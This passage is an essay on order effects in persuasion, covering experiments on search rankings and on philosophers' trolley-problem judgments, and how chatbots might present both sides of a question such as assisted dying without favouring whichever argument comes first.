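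A warning is therefore most useful when the writer knows which way the order sways readers. In Epstein's search experiments, the banner could name the candidate the ranking favoured, and it cut the ranking's effect by almost half. The writer of a two-paragraph text usually doesn't know whether the first or second paragraph has the advantage. She could warn readers about both possibilities, but this may be too vague to help, because they still wouldn't know which way to correct or how far.

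Developers sometimes try the same thing with models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling an AI judge that the order of the answers should not influence its evaluation. Relying on this without a test would be unwise. When Alessa and colleagues told one model to summarise reviews without bias, the share of its summaries that favoured the opening rose.

### Whether expertise and reflection protect readers

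Readers who know a subject well and think carefully may not need a remedy. Professional philosophers are a good test of this, because they are trained to weigh arguments and many have known the boxcar cases, usually called trolley problems, for decades.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared philosophers with two groups of non-philosophers and found order effects of similar size in all three. But the philosophers might have answered too quickly, or the order might have swayed only those without settled views. The 2015 experiment, with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, was designed to test these possibilities.

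Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments for and against each action, and how they would respond to a different version or description of the case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. They were also less likely to give both boxcar cases the same rating (39% against 54%), so the instructions did affect their judgments, but the order effect was no smaller.

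Being a philosopher didn't clearly help either, although the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small difference between philosophers and non-philosophers. Nor did being familiar with the cases, claiming expertise in them or reporting a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists seemed more sensitive to order, but there were only 99 of them and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

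Wording also affected the philosophers. On the first disease or nuclear problem, 79% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32% when they were described as people saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

The effect on general principles is less certain. Many philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect, which in this experiment meant that using someone's death to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had judged the switch case first, compared with 46% if they had judged the push case first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%. The order of examples may therefore change how experts judge a case without changing the principles they hold.

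We should also be careful about applying these results to two-sided texts. The participants judged two cases, not two arguments about one question, and they rated each case before moving on. Someone who has just said that pushing the hiker is very bad may feel she has to be consistent when she judges the switch case. A reader who takes in both sides before forming an opinion doesn't face that pressure. A minute and a half of reflection is also much less than a philosopher would spend on a paper, though probably more than most people spend on a chatbot's answer.

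Even so, the results give developers little reason to expect a note saying "please consider both sides carefully" to remove an order effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how choices are presented, or training people with feedback, might work better than expertise or reflection.

### Telling readers that the order is random

A chatbot could add a short note such as "A random draw decided which side comes first." Some readers treat the order as evidence of which side is better supported. Once a reader believes the order was random, it should no longer change her opinion.

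Igou and Bless's experiments support this, since order effects disappeared when readers had less reason to expect the important arguments in a particular place. California's elections are less encouraging, because the first name on the ballot still gains votes even though a public draw sets the order. But a note directly above an answer is much harder to miss than an announcement weeks before an election.

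The note can't help readers who stop after the first paragraph, or those who give the last argument more weight because they remember it better. Researchers could measure how much it helps by randomizing both the order of the arguments and whether the note appears. The note would have to be true. If the supporters came first because the model usually writes them first, claiming that a draw decided the order would be worse than leaving the note out.

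### Tables and reading both orders

A side-by-side table may weaken order effects, although the research on decision aids doesn't establish this. A table works well for figures such as the chance of a blood clot with and without a drug, but an argument that needs three connected steps is hard to follow in a narrow cell. The writer should also randomize which side gets the left-hand column.

Alternating short arguments from the two sides helps in ordinary prose, because readers who stop early will have seen something from both. In Epstein's experiment, alternating removed the large effect of biased search rankings. But a text that gives each side one paragraph with a single argument already alternates, so this remedy doesn't change it.

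Showing one reader both orders, much as one might run an AI judge twice, adds to the imbalance if the first and last positions both carry an advantage. When an answer presents the supporters' case, then the opponents', and then both again in reverse, the supporters get both the first word and the last. Repeating the original order may be better, because it gives one side the first word and the other the last, but few people would want to read the same two paragraphs twice.

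### Letting the reader choose

A chatbot could instead offer two buttons, one for the case for assisted dying and one for the case against, so that the reader, rather than the developer, chooses which argument she reads first. The risk is that she opens only the side she already agrees with, whereas in ordinary paragraphs the other side is in front of her when she finishes the first. To reduce this risk, the chatbot could show both cases in full after she chooses which comes first.

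As with search results, letting readers choose which side to read first also makes the effect of order harder to measure, because people who start with the supporters' case may already favour assisted dying. To measure it, the developer would still have to assign some readers to an order at random.

One of the buttons also has to come first. Economists choosing what to read from NBER's email were much more likely to open the paper at the top, even though they could pick any paper. Two clearly labelled buttons are easier to compare than 20 titles, so the advantage of coming first should be smaller, but the developer would still need to randomize the order of the buttons.
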